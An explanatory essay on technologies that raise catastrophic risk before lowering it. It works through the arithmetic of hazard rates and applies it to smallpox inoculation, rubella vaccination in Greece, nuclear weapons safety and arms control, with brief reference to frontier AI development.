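# Technologies that raise catastrophic risk before they lower it, and how to judge the net effect

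## The claim, and how risk adds up over time

Defenders of some technologies argue that these make a catastrophe more likely for a time and less likely afterwards. Smallpox inoculation is an early example. Inoculators deliberately gave healthy people a usually milder infection. A few died of it, but the survivors gained protection against a disease that killed far more. People have since made similar claims about nuclear weapons (which could destroy whole countries but may also deter great wars), technology for deflecting asteroids, laboratory work on dangerous viruses, tools that find software flaws, and advanced artificial intelligence. Some economists extend the claim to economic growth as a whole.

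The size of the feared disaster varies between these cases. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes death or ruin on a very large scale, from a city to the whole species. The most extreme form is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The same arithmetic applies to all of these risks.

Judging such a technology means comparing the world that has it with a counterfactual, and the result depends heavily on which counterfactual is used. It could be a world that never gets the technology, one that gets it later, or one that gets it after another invention has helped prepare the world for it.

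### Three readings of the claim

"Dangerous at first, safer in the end" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

- The *end-state reading*: once things settle down, the yearly risk is below its level before the technology.
- The *total-risk reading*: over a stated period, say a century, the whole chance of catastrophe is lower than in a world without the technology.
- The *timing reading*: the whole chance of catastrophe is lower than it would have been had the technology come later.

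Showing that risk has fallen from its peak establishes none of these. The peak may have been very high, and risk may still be higher than it was before the rise.

The end-state reading is the easiest to check, since it needs only the yearly risk before and the yearly risk after. The total-risk reading also requires knowing how high the risk was during the dangerous stretch and how long it lasted, as well as choosing a period to measure, which depends partly on what one cares about. The timing reading is harder still, because it depends on what people would have done with the extra years.

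### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

To set a dangerous decade against a safer century one needs a common unit. The usual one is the hazard rate: the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a stretch of time gives the cumulative risk, H, and the chance of getting through the stretch is

S = e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718… The probability of catastrophe is one minus S.

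In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. It is a little under 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if the earlier ones passed safely. A small H can be read as a percentage with little error, but the error grows with H. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and no finite H reaches 100%.

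On a graph of the hazard rate against time, H is the area under the curve. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that survival without any time limit is possible only if the whole area is finite, which roughly requires the world to keep getting safer. Suppose a technology leaves a permanent residual risk (the hazard that remains once the period of raised risk is over) of 0.05% a year. The chance of survival then falls below 50% after about 1,390 years and below 1% within 10,000. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every fifty years, the area is about 0.072 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 93%. So a technology can satisfy the end-state reading by a wide margin and still only delay a catastrophe.

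The hazard can take three broad courses after a risky technology arrives. This example assumes a world with a hazard of 0.1% a year and a technology that raises it to 0.4% for ten years. The figures are invented, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Course of the hazard | Yearly hazard after year 10 | Chance of surviving 30 years | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 0.1% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
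| Rises and stays up | 0.4% | 88.7% | 67.0% |
| Rises and falls part of the way | 0.2% | 92.3% | 80.3% |
| Rises and falls below its start | 0.05% | 95.1% | 91.9% |

In year eleven of the part-way course, the hazard halves, and people living then might reasonably feel that the worst was over. They would be right, but the technology would still be a net loss, because each further year adds twice the annual risk from before the technology and the gap in cumulative risk keeps widening. Only the course whose hazard ends below its starting level ever catches up with having no technology, which in this example happens in year 70. Its cumulative risk over the first 30 years is still higher than it would be without the technology.

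### State risk and transition risk

A hazard curve shows how much risk there is in each year but not what causes it, and whether hurrying helps depends on the cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the standard distinction between state risks and transition risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition and doesn't depend on how long the world stays there afterwards.

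Natural dangers are mostly state risks. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can. Holding nuclear arsenals is a man-made state risk. With a state risk, there is always some reason to get out of the condition sooner. According to the entry, there is no such presumption for transition risks, in favor of either acting sooner or waiting. A step with a 3% chance of disaster is as risky next year as this year, unless people use the time to make it safer.

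Many technologies carry both state risk and transition risk. Gan treats frontier AI as having a state risk for each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and a transition risk for each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. During a pause, transition risk stops but state risk continues.

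The two kinds of risk combine by adding their cumulative hazards, not their probabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a related model of AI development, starts from an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and assigns half of that hazard to state risk. Each half, 0.693, would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe on its own, and together they make 75%, not 100%. Removing one kind of risk entirely would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by 25 percentage points, a good deal less than its half share of the hazard might suggest.

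### A worked example

Suppose the baseline hazard is 0.1% a year. A new technology carries a one-off transition risk of 3% and then cuts the hazard to 0.05% a year. Judged only by its end state, the technology lowers risk, because it halves the yearly hazard.

On the total-risk reading, whether the technology lowers risk depends on the period considered. A one-off risk of 3% is a cumulative hazard of 0.0305 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.97). The technology then lowers the annual hazard by 0.0005 relative to the baseline, so the two paths break even after about 61 years (0.0305 divided by 0.0005). Over 30 years the chance of survival is 95.6% with the technology and 97.0% without it. Over 100 years it is 92.3% with and 90.5% without, and over 500 years it is 75.5% with and 60.7% without. Two people could therefore agree on these numbers but disagree about the technology if one plans for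 the next 30 years and the other for the next 100. Anyone who discounts later years will also want the technology to do more than break even.

The 61-year wait is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. Doubling the transition risk to 6% roughly doubles the wait, to 124 years. But if the technology cuts the hazard only to 0.09% instead of 0.05%, the wait grows to about 305 years. The yearly reduction in risk is the difference between two small and poorly known numbers, so an error in either can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

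The baseline risk matters just as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 per year. A technology that removed this natural risk completely but carried a one-off 3% chance of extinction would take at least 26,000 years to prevent as much risk as it added. Such a technology can look worthwhile within a human planning horizon only if the baseline risk is far higher than the natural rate, which means that people must already be creating serious risks themselves. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the complementary point that standing still is not perfectly safe once any risky technology exists, contrary to what some models assume.

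On the timing reading, we compare going ahead at once with waiting. Each year of delay keeps the world at a hazard of 0.1% instead of 0.05%, so a wait of twenty years adds 0.01 to the cumulative risk. The wait lowers total risk only if it brings the transition risk down from 3% to below about 2%. If people use the twenty years well and get it down to 1%, survival over the century is 93.2%, compared with 92.3% from going ahead at once. In that case the technology passes on the end-state reading and on the total-risk reading over a century, but fails on the timing reading. If they waste the twenty years and the risk stays at 3%, survival is 91.4%, which is worse than going ahead at once. Gan says that for AI, extra time is worth having only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does so.

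The reverse can happen too. If the transition risk is instead 8%, and stays there however long people wait, the chance of surviving the century is 87.5% if the technology comes now, 86.6% if it comes in twenty years, and 90.5% if it never comes. Someone who is sure that a rival will build it anyway will compare the first two figures and hurry, while someone who thinks a treaty could hold will look at the third. They may agree on how dangerous the technology is and disagree only about what would happen if they held back.

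A low total risk over a century also doesn't guarantee a good end state. A technology might hold the hazard at 0.02% for fifty years and then, as the danger adapts to it, leave the hazard at 0.15%. Its cumulative risk would stay below the baseline until year 130 and exceed it from then on.

### The "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the idea that humanity as a whole is passing through such a dangerous stretch its best-known name, the "time of perils". In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a progression that many planets might share. Intelligent life discovers science and soon gains powers that can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations set limits on what they will do and pass safely through the time of perils, while others perish. In a footnote he wrote of a civilization that has "survived its adolescence", and the comparison with a reckless teenager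 is still used.

Sagan gave the argument its usual form in a reply to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott had reasoned from the age of the species alone that humans would last at least another 12 years and at most 8 million, each limit at a confidence of 97.5%. Sagan objected that the present is not typical, because it is the first time a species can destroy itself and also the first time one can settle other worlds, which would protect it from any single disaster. He concluded that the short-term prospects are worse than Gott's figures suggest, and that the long-term prospects are better for those who survive that long. He also pointed out that people are slow to notice new dangers. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but by his account scientists understood the global effects of a thermonuclear war only in 1983. If that lag is normal, people living through a dangerous period probably underestimate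 the hazard.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk at about one in a hundred over the twentieth century and about one in six over the present century. Spread evenly over each century, that is a rise from about 0.01% a year to about 0.18%. He offered these figures as best guesses and warned that they could not be precise. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that by a precipice he meant a narrow ledge that humanity has to cross, not a cliff from which one can simply step back.

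Ord inferred from the size of the risk that the dangerous period must be short. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity's odds of survival drop below even in under four hundred years, so it must either bring the risk down to a sustainable level or destroy itself. This inference is sound, but it shows only that the period will end, not that it will end safely. A high risk today is, by itself, equally good evidence for a future in which the risk falls and for one in which it rises and stays high.

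The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is unusually high now but will become permanently low if humanity survives this period. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that its supporters have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree, and they built their model of economic growth partly to supply the missing argument.

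## Smallpox inoculation

Unlike the time of perils, which is a claim about a future that nobody can check, smallpox inoculation is a smaller case with a known outcome. It prompted one of the first calculations of whether an immediate danger was worth accepting for the protection that followed. *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth‐century cities* (Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz, 2015) reports that smallpox accounted for 10 to 20% of burials in British towns of the eighteenth century. Most of the dead were young children.

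People who survived smallpox almost never caught it again. Inoculation, also called variolation, made use of this by putting matter from a smallpox pustule into the skin of a healthy person. The practice came from China and India. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) credits Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the English ambassador in Constantinople, with bringing it from Turkey to England in 1721.

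Inoculation used live smallpox virus, so the infection, though usually mild, was sometimes fatal. Patients could also infect others, who got ordinary smallpox with its usual death rate. An 1811 letter to a medical journal, *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, describes a case that the physician Robert Willan recorded in 1796. Seventeen people caught smallpox from one inoculated child, whose parents kept a shop in a small court, and eight of them died.

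English villages often dealt with this by inoculating everyone at risk at the same time, usually when an epidemic threatened. Large towns couldn't do so because infants and migrants arrived all the time.

Boston tried inoculation during an epidemic in 1721. *Remarks on the Early History of Medicine in America* recounts that the minister Cotton Mather persuaded the physician Zabdiel Boylston to try it, that Boylston began with his own son and two servants, and that preachers and crowds attacked him for it. The usual totals are 844 deaths among nearly 6,000 people who caught smallpox naturally, about one in seven, and six deaths among the roughly 250 people Boylston inoculated, about one in forty.

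These two rates overstate the advantage, because the first applies only to people who caught the disease. At those odds, inoculation lowered a person's own risk of death if the chance of catching smallpox naturally was above about one in six. In Boston, a town of some 11,000 people, it was at least one in two. Boylston's patients still came out well ahead, by a factor of about three rather than six. (They were volunteers, so even this comparison is rough.)

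The figures leave out anyone the patients infected. The Boston physician William Douglass blamed inoculation for the speed of the epidemic. According to *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, another letter of 1811, he pointed out that the previous outbreak, nineteen years before, had spread slowly and killed fewer than 400. By 1721, however, the town was larger and had nineteen years' worth of children who had never been exposed to smallpox, so his comparison can't show how much inoculation contributed to the epidemic.

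### Bernoulli's calculation

In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli tried to settle the matter for a whole population. Bernoulli and Blower's *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (2004) contains his memoir in English and a commentary by the biomathematician Sally Blower. Because doctors kept no registers of the age at which people caught smallpox, Bernoulli assumed that each year one in eight of those who had not yet had the disease would catch it, and that one in eight of those who caught it would die, whatever their age.

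His result can be rebuilt in a few lines. Take all the people who would be alive at age x if smallpox did not exist. A share e^(−x/8) of them would have escaped infection so far. The rest would have caught it, and seven-eighths of those would have survived. Smallpox therefore leaves alive a share

7/8 + (1/8)e^(−x/8)

of the people who would otherwise be living. This is about 94% at age five, and it approaches seven-eighths in adults, nearly all of whom have had the disease. Dividing an ordinary life table by this share gives the life table of a world without smallpox.

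Bernoulli started with 1,300 newborns and used the astronomer Edmond Halley's table for the city of Breslau. He asked what would happen if inoculation at birth killed some infants but freed everyone else from smallpox. The table below gives the survivors at several ages, first with a 1 in 200 risk of dying from inoculation, which he considered pessimistic, and then with a far higher risk.

| Age | Smallpox, no inoculation | No smallpox at all | Inoculation kills 1 in 200 | Inoculation kills 100 in 943 |
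|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,294 | 1,162 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,017 | 1,012 | 909 |
| 5 | 732 | 780 | 776 | 697 |
| 15 | 628 | 705 | 701 | 630 |
| 25 | 565 | 644 | 641 | 576 |
| Average life | 26 years 7 months | 29 years 9 months | 29 years 7 months | 26 years 7 months |

Smallpox reduced a newborn's life expectancy by a little over three years. Inoculation could prevent that loss, and a 1 in 200 risk of dying from the procedure reduced the gain by less than two months. The gain disappeared only when the risk reached 100 in 943, or 10.6%, and Bernoulli concluded that inoculating newborns did more good than harm below this level.

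That threshold depends on whether one counts deaths or years of life. In his figures, smallpox kills about 98 of the 1,300 by the age of 24, or 7.6%. An operation that killed between 7.6% and 10.6% of newborns would therefore kill more people than smallpox did, but it would still lengthen the average life, because so many infants died of other causes. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that a child who had reached five could expect 14.5 more years of life than a newborn could, so a death at five took away more years than a death at birth.

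### D'Alembert's objections

The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert attacked the memoir before the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1760. He objected that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it must vary with age, and that the model had no foundation without data on this. He was right that both chances vary with age. Dietz and Heesterbeek examined old records and found that the disease was least deadly at around age fifteen in Verona, and that children in The Hague were most likely to catch it at about seven.

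D'Alembert also had a solution to the problem. Dividing the recorded smallpox deaths at each age by the number of people alive at that age gives the hazard rate from smallpox. If these rates add up to H by a given age, multiplying the observed survivors by e^H gives the number who would be alive without the disease. The method needs no assumption about how people become infected, and researchers have since applied it to cancer and heart disease. It doesn't by itself support or refute Bernoulli's conclusion, because it needs death records by age, which Bernoulli did not have.

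D'Alembert's other objections concern the choice itself and apply well beyond smallpox. For one, he doubted that average lifespan was the right thing to compare, because inoculation could kill within weeks while the years it added lay far off. He observed that people fear a small, near danger more than a large, distant one. *Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024), a history of the mathematics of chance, reports that Condorcet and Laplace, two leading mathematicians of the time, saw merit in this. Voltaire had described the same reaction in the 1730s, writing that people on the continent thought the English mad for giving their children a disease for certain "merely to prevent an uncertain evil" (reprinted in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*).

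By Bernoulli's figures, a child who had never had smallpox had about a 1 in 768 chance each month of catching it and dying. Inoculation carried a 1 in 200 risk of death, which roughly quadrupled the danger for the month of the operation. But the natural risk accumulated, and after about four months it exceeded the risk from inoculation. A parent would have had to discount the future very steeply to refuse on those terms.

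At the death rate among Boylston's patients, about 1 in 40, inoculation would take 21 months to prevent as many deaths as it caused. In a village where smallpox was ten times rarer than Bernoulli assumed, even the safer operation would take more than three years. Inoculation exchanged a state risk for a transition risk, so it was less worthwhile where the state risk was low. D'Alembert's objection about timing was therefore weak for a city child but much stronger for a villager.

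He also held that a calculation for the whole population ignored the particular person who had to decide. Bernoulli gave him good reason to worry by arguing that even at a risk of 100 in 943, the state would benefit, because the losses fell on infants and the gains came at ages when people could work and have children. Bernoulli said the deaths would be only of "children useless to the State". In the last column of the table, a child's chance of reaching its first birthday falls from 77% to 70%, while its chance of reaching twenty-five rises from 43% to 44%, a trade few parents would accept.

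If inoculation kills 1 in 200, public and private interests no longer conflict, because an inoculated child is more likely than an uninoculated one to reach every birthday from the first onwards. The size of the risk therefore determines the gap between the two interests when only the patient is considered. Contagion can create the opposite conflict, in which inoculation benefits the patient but harms others, as in the shop Willan described, where the family gained protection and the neighbours died.

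D'Alembert, like his opponent, ultimately recommended inoculation, according to *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) reports that he wanted better data first, and that he wanted the families of people who died of the operation to receive compensation or a memorial medal. Compensation makes sense here because an average gain of three years of life doesn't help a family that loses a child.

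### Whether inoculation reduced deaths overall

Bernoulli's calculation assumes that a country inoculates every newborn and thereby eliminates smallpox, which no country did. He tried to allow for contagion. Blower explains that Bernoulli expected universal inoculation to produce more infections than natural smallpox did, in a ratio of 13 to 8, but assumed that each would be thirteen times milder and a quarter as easy to pass on. On those assumptions, natural smallpox was 32 times as dangerous. But this ratio compares two totals and doesn't account for the chains of infection in a partly inoculated town.

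Doctors at the time argued over whether burial lists showed that inoculation was spreading smallpox. Adams, in *Arguments against Interfering with Small-Pox Inoculation*, suggested that if deaths had risen at all, another reason may have been that the rich lost their terror of the disease once they were inoculated and grew careless.

Historians agree that fewer adults died of smallpox in London towards the end of the eighteenth century. Adults made up about 20% of the city's smallpox burials before 1770 and only 5 to 10% after 1775. Most of these adults were migrants from country districts where the disease was rare, and historians also agree that rural inoculation protected some of them. They still disagree about whether inoculation reduced deaths among children born in the city. Razzell (2011), in *The decline of adult smallpox in eighteenth‐century London*, used burials from the parish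 of St Mary Whitechapel to challenge the age pattern that Davenport and colleagues had found elsewhere in London. He argues that inoculation spread gradually and reduced deaths among children too.

Davenport and colleagues replied with new evidence from the parish of St Martin in the Fields. They linked baptisms to burials, family by family, which gave them a more reliable count of the children at risk. The chance of dying from smallpox before the age of two rose from about 41 per 1,000 in 1752–66 to 54 per 1,000 in 1775–99, then fell to 19 per 1,000 in 1800–12, after vaccination had begun. Burials in Manchester followed a similar pattern.

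The three historians think it possible in theory, but unlikely, that inoculation caused the rise. The change came suddenly, within about ten years, and then held steady, while inoculation grew slowly. They suspect that a more infectious strain of the virus appeared around 1770, though they admit there is little direct evidence for this.

Their data make it hard to believe that inoculation greatly reduced smallpox among children in large towns. The data don't rule out a smaller benefit, because if the virus had become more infectious, child deaths might have risen further without inoculation. Smallpox deaths clearly fell in some groups, such as the children of London's Quakers, who probably took up inoculation early. So the case for inoculating an individual patient is strong, but nobody has shown a net gain for the population of a large city before 1800.

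### From Jenner's vaccine to eradication

The English physician Edward Jenner removed most of the danger by using a different virus. In 1796 he infected a boy with cowpox, a much milder disease that protects against smallpox because the two viruses are similar. He published his results in 1798. Vaccination did not infect people with smallpox, so a town could vaccinate a few people at a time without risking an outbreak. The parish of St Martin in the Fields, which had paid for almost no inoculation, ordered the vaccination of every child in its workhouse in 1813. Parliament banned inoculation with smallpox in 1840 and made vaccination of infants compulsory in 1853. By the end of the century, smallpox no longer circulated in England.

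Inoculation helped Jenner test his vaccine. He gave a boy cowpox, later inoculated him with smallpox, and found that he stayed well. Some of the credit for the vaccine may therefore belong to the riskier technique, but how much depends on how long the discovery would have taken without it, which nobody can know.

Smallpox could be eradicated without vaccinating everyone. If one case infects R₀ others when nobody is immune, the disease dies out once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R₀, because each case then infects fewer than one new person on average. Blower cites estimates of R₀ for smallpox from 3.5 to 12, which put the threshold between 71% and 92%. Reported vaccination coverage during the eradication campaign ranged from 77% to 95%. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

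Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, but some risk remains. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep live smallpox virus, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories before. Countries stopped routine vaccination after eradication, so most people born since then have no immunity, and far more people would be vulnerable to a release today than in 1970. Blower adds that an attacker might alter the virus to make it deadlier or release it in many places at once.

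Smallpox is usually said to have killed about two million people a year in the late 1960s. At that rate, it would have killed some 90 million people since 1980 without eradication, so a future release would have to be among the worst disasters in history to cancel out the benefit. The yearly chance of such a release still matters, because this is a state risk that lasts as long as the virus stocks do.

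### Rubella in Greece

A safe vaccine can also do harm if too few people get it. Rubella is mild in children, but infection early in pregnancy can kill the fetus or cause congenital rubella syndrome, a group of severe birth defects that includes deafness and heart disease. Before vaccination, most girls caught rubella in childhood and were immune before they had children. Vaccinating some infants slows the spread of the virus, so unvaccinated girls are more likely to reach adulthood without immunity.

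In a simple model of a disease that circulates steadily, the share of the population that can still catch it settles at about 1/R₀. Vaccinating half of all children halves the number who enter that group, so those who do enter stay in it about twice as long before being infected, and the average age at infection roughly doubles.

Greece came close to this. Doctors there began giving the vaccine to one-year-olds around 1975, without any policy to reach most children or to protect older girls (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999, *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece*). Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. The average age at infection was 8.5 years in Athens in the early 1960s and 17 among patients in the Athens region during the 1993 epidemic. The proportion of pregnant women in Athens without immunity rose from 12% in 1971–75 to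 36% in 1990–91.

Doctors in Greece reported fewer rubella cases in 1993 than in the 1983 epidemic, but more people aged fifteen or over caught it. Twenty-five babies were then born with confirmed congenital rubella, a rate of 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven died. The three researchers believe this was probably the country's largest outbreak of congenital rubella since 1950.

That last claim is the weakest part of their case, because Greece had no system for recording congenital rubella. *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee* (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024) gives rates of 80 to 400 per 100,000 births for epidemics before the vaccine. The Greek figure is well below that range, partly because it covers only severe, confirmed cases, and earlier Greek epidemics may have done damage that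 nobody counted. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think it unlikely that doctors would have missed an outbreak of that size. The rise in the age of infection and the growing share of pregnant women without immunity are better documented, and the theory predicts both.

The vaccination coverage needed depends on the aim. With a perfect vaccine, eliminating rubella requires 80% coverage if R₀ is 5 and 60% if it is 2.5. Avoiding an increase in congenital rubella requires less, because infections can fall enough to outweigh the shift towards older ages. The Greek researchers cite a threshold of 50 to 60% for developed countries, but since 2000 WHO has advised countries to introduce the vaccine only if they can reach 80%.

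That rule may now be too cautious. Lambach and colleagues report that newer estimates of R₀ are typically between 2 and 3 across much of Africa and Asia. In a model of Nigeria, every state needed less than 80% coverage to avoid an increase. *Implications of spatially heterogeneous vaccination coverage for the risk of congenital rubella syndrome in South Africa* reports simulations in which coverage below 80% cut congenital rubella by a factor of three over thirty years. Waiting for 80% also does harm, since babies are born with the syndrome in the meantime.

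In these models, congenital rubella falls as soon as vaccination begins, but where coverage is too low it rises again ten to fifteen years later, as unprotected girls grow up. A health ministry that checked its results after five years would see only the improvement. The usual remedy is to vaccinate everyone from nine months to about fifteen years old when the programme starts, then repeat campaigns for younger children every few years. In the Nigerian model, such campaigns prevented the later rise in every state, even where routine coverage stayed low.

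## Nuclear weapons

The danger from inoculation ended when a safer vaccine replaced it, but nothing has replaced nuclear weapons, and nine countries still hold them. Their owners handle them more carefully than they did in the 1950s and 1960s, which makes nuclear weapons the leading candidate for a technology whose risk rose and then partly fell. Catastrophe here means a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, the threshold Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) set in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey of expert opinion.

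### Bombers, unlocked weapons and false alarms

In the 1950s the United States relied mostly on bombers at a limited number of airfields. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, warned that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy most of them on the ground. Forces that can't survive a first strike endanger both sides, because the country that owns them has a reason to attack first in a crisis and to act on a warning before checking it. The Air Force responded by keeping a third of its bombers, and later half, ready to take off within about fifteen minutes. For most of the 1960s it also kept around a dozen B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air at all times.

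Early weapons had no coded locks, so anyone who got hold of one had most of what they needed to use it. When members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960, they found American bombs already loaded on German fighter planes, guarded by one American sentry with a rifle. Designers could also badly misjudge their own weapons. Michael Nielsen (2026) notes in *Which Future?* that the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert turned out to react.

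On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The forces of the break-up pulled out one bomb's arming rods, just as a deliberate release would have done. Its timer ran, its parachute opened, and on landing it sent a firing signal. It didn't explode because one crew-controlled switch in the cockpit was still set to "safe". An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety, later concluded that only this low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster, and that a short circuit during the break-up could have closed it.

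The warning systems failed in other ways. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, and screens there showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the latter without the president on board. Officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars, saw no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

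The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system that had been in service for about a year reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the error.

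Nielsen credits Petrov and the naval officer Vasili Arkhipov with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. Arkhipov was aboard a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American ships dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. By some accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov talked him out of it. Nielsen's claim is probably too strong for both men, because Petrov's superiors could also have doubted five missiles that no radar confirmed, and nobody knows how President Kennedy would have answered a torpedo. Even so, it is hard to call a system safe if it relies on operators guessing correctly that the equipment is wrong.

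### How later measures lowered the risk

Permissive action links are coded locks inside nuclear weapons. Without the right code, the arming circuit stays disconnected, and in later versions repeated wrong guesses disable the weapon. Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. They guard against theft and against an officer acting alone, but not against a president who sends the right code because of a false alarm. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

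Designers also made accidental nuclear explosions less likely. In crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in several bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, because explosives that go off unevenly don't compress the core enough. After Thule, the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert, which removed the risk of more crashes on those flights.

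The first American submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960. An enemy that can't find the submarines can't destroy them, so a president who hears of an attack can wait for the facts and still retaliate. Of about 1,770 American warheads now deployed, roughly 970 are on submarines, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Another 400 are on land-based missiles. Russia knows where the silos are, so a president who waits may lose those missiles, as was already the case with bombers.

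Warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket soon after launch, and radars pick up the warheads some minutes later. Because the two work on different physical principles, one fault is unlikely to cause false alarms in both. If each gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random, the two alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. This estimate holds only if the faults are independent. The 1979 error arose in the computers that displayed the data, so a second set of sensors could not have prevented it. Comparing the display with the sensor data exposed the error, but a leader needs time to make that comparison.

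Photographic satellites reduced a different danger, that of arming against an imagined threat. Around 1960 many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by late 1961 satellite pictures had shown that it had only a handful. The same satellites later made arms treaties possible, because each side could count the other's silos without permission.

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, so that their leaders could communicate faster. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other of accidents that might look like an attack. Such arrangements let a leader who doesn't want war ask the other side what has happened, though they can't stop a leader who does.

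Treaties then limited the weapons themselves. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, this helped lead to the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a category of American and Soviet missiles, and the START I agreement of 1991, which required large cuts in long-range weapons. Some of the missiles that the INF Treaty removed could have reached their targets in about ten minutes, so the treaty may have mattered more because it gave leaders more time to decide than because it reduced the number of weapons.

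### Warhead numbers and the end of New START

The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 in January 2026, about 83% fewer. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, around 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The number on high alert matters most for false alarms, because a warhead in storage can't be launched within minutes of a mistaken warning.

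The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, the ninth annual increase in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). That increase is small compared with the arsenals of the 1980s, but it means that disarmament in any useful sense has stopped.

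New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, with on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. The warhead limit seems to have had some effect, as Russia reported 1,549 in its September 2022 declaration, cited in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so inspections and data exchanges had lapsed well before the treaty expired.

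Vladimir Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States did not take up the offer because it does not want to restrain its own forces while China builds up, and it wants China in any new agreement. The article adds that the 1971 agreement on accidents remains in force. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that has now passed. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen, repeated the sentence from 1985 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

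The United States and Russia could both exceed the old limits without building new missiles. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve and could put some of them on existing launchers, and The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar option for Russia. There is little sign so far of a rush to expand. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than a year earlier, and note that the large increase in shorter-range weapons the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not happened.

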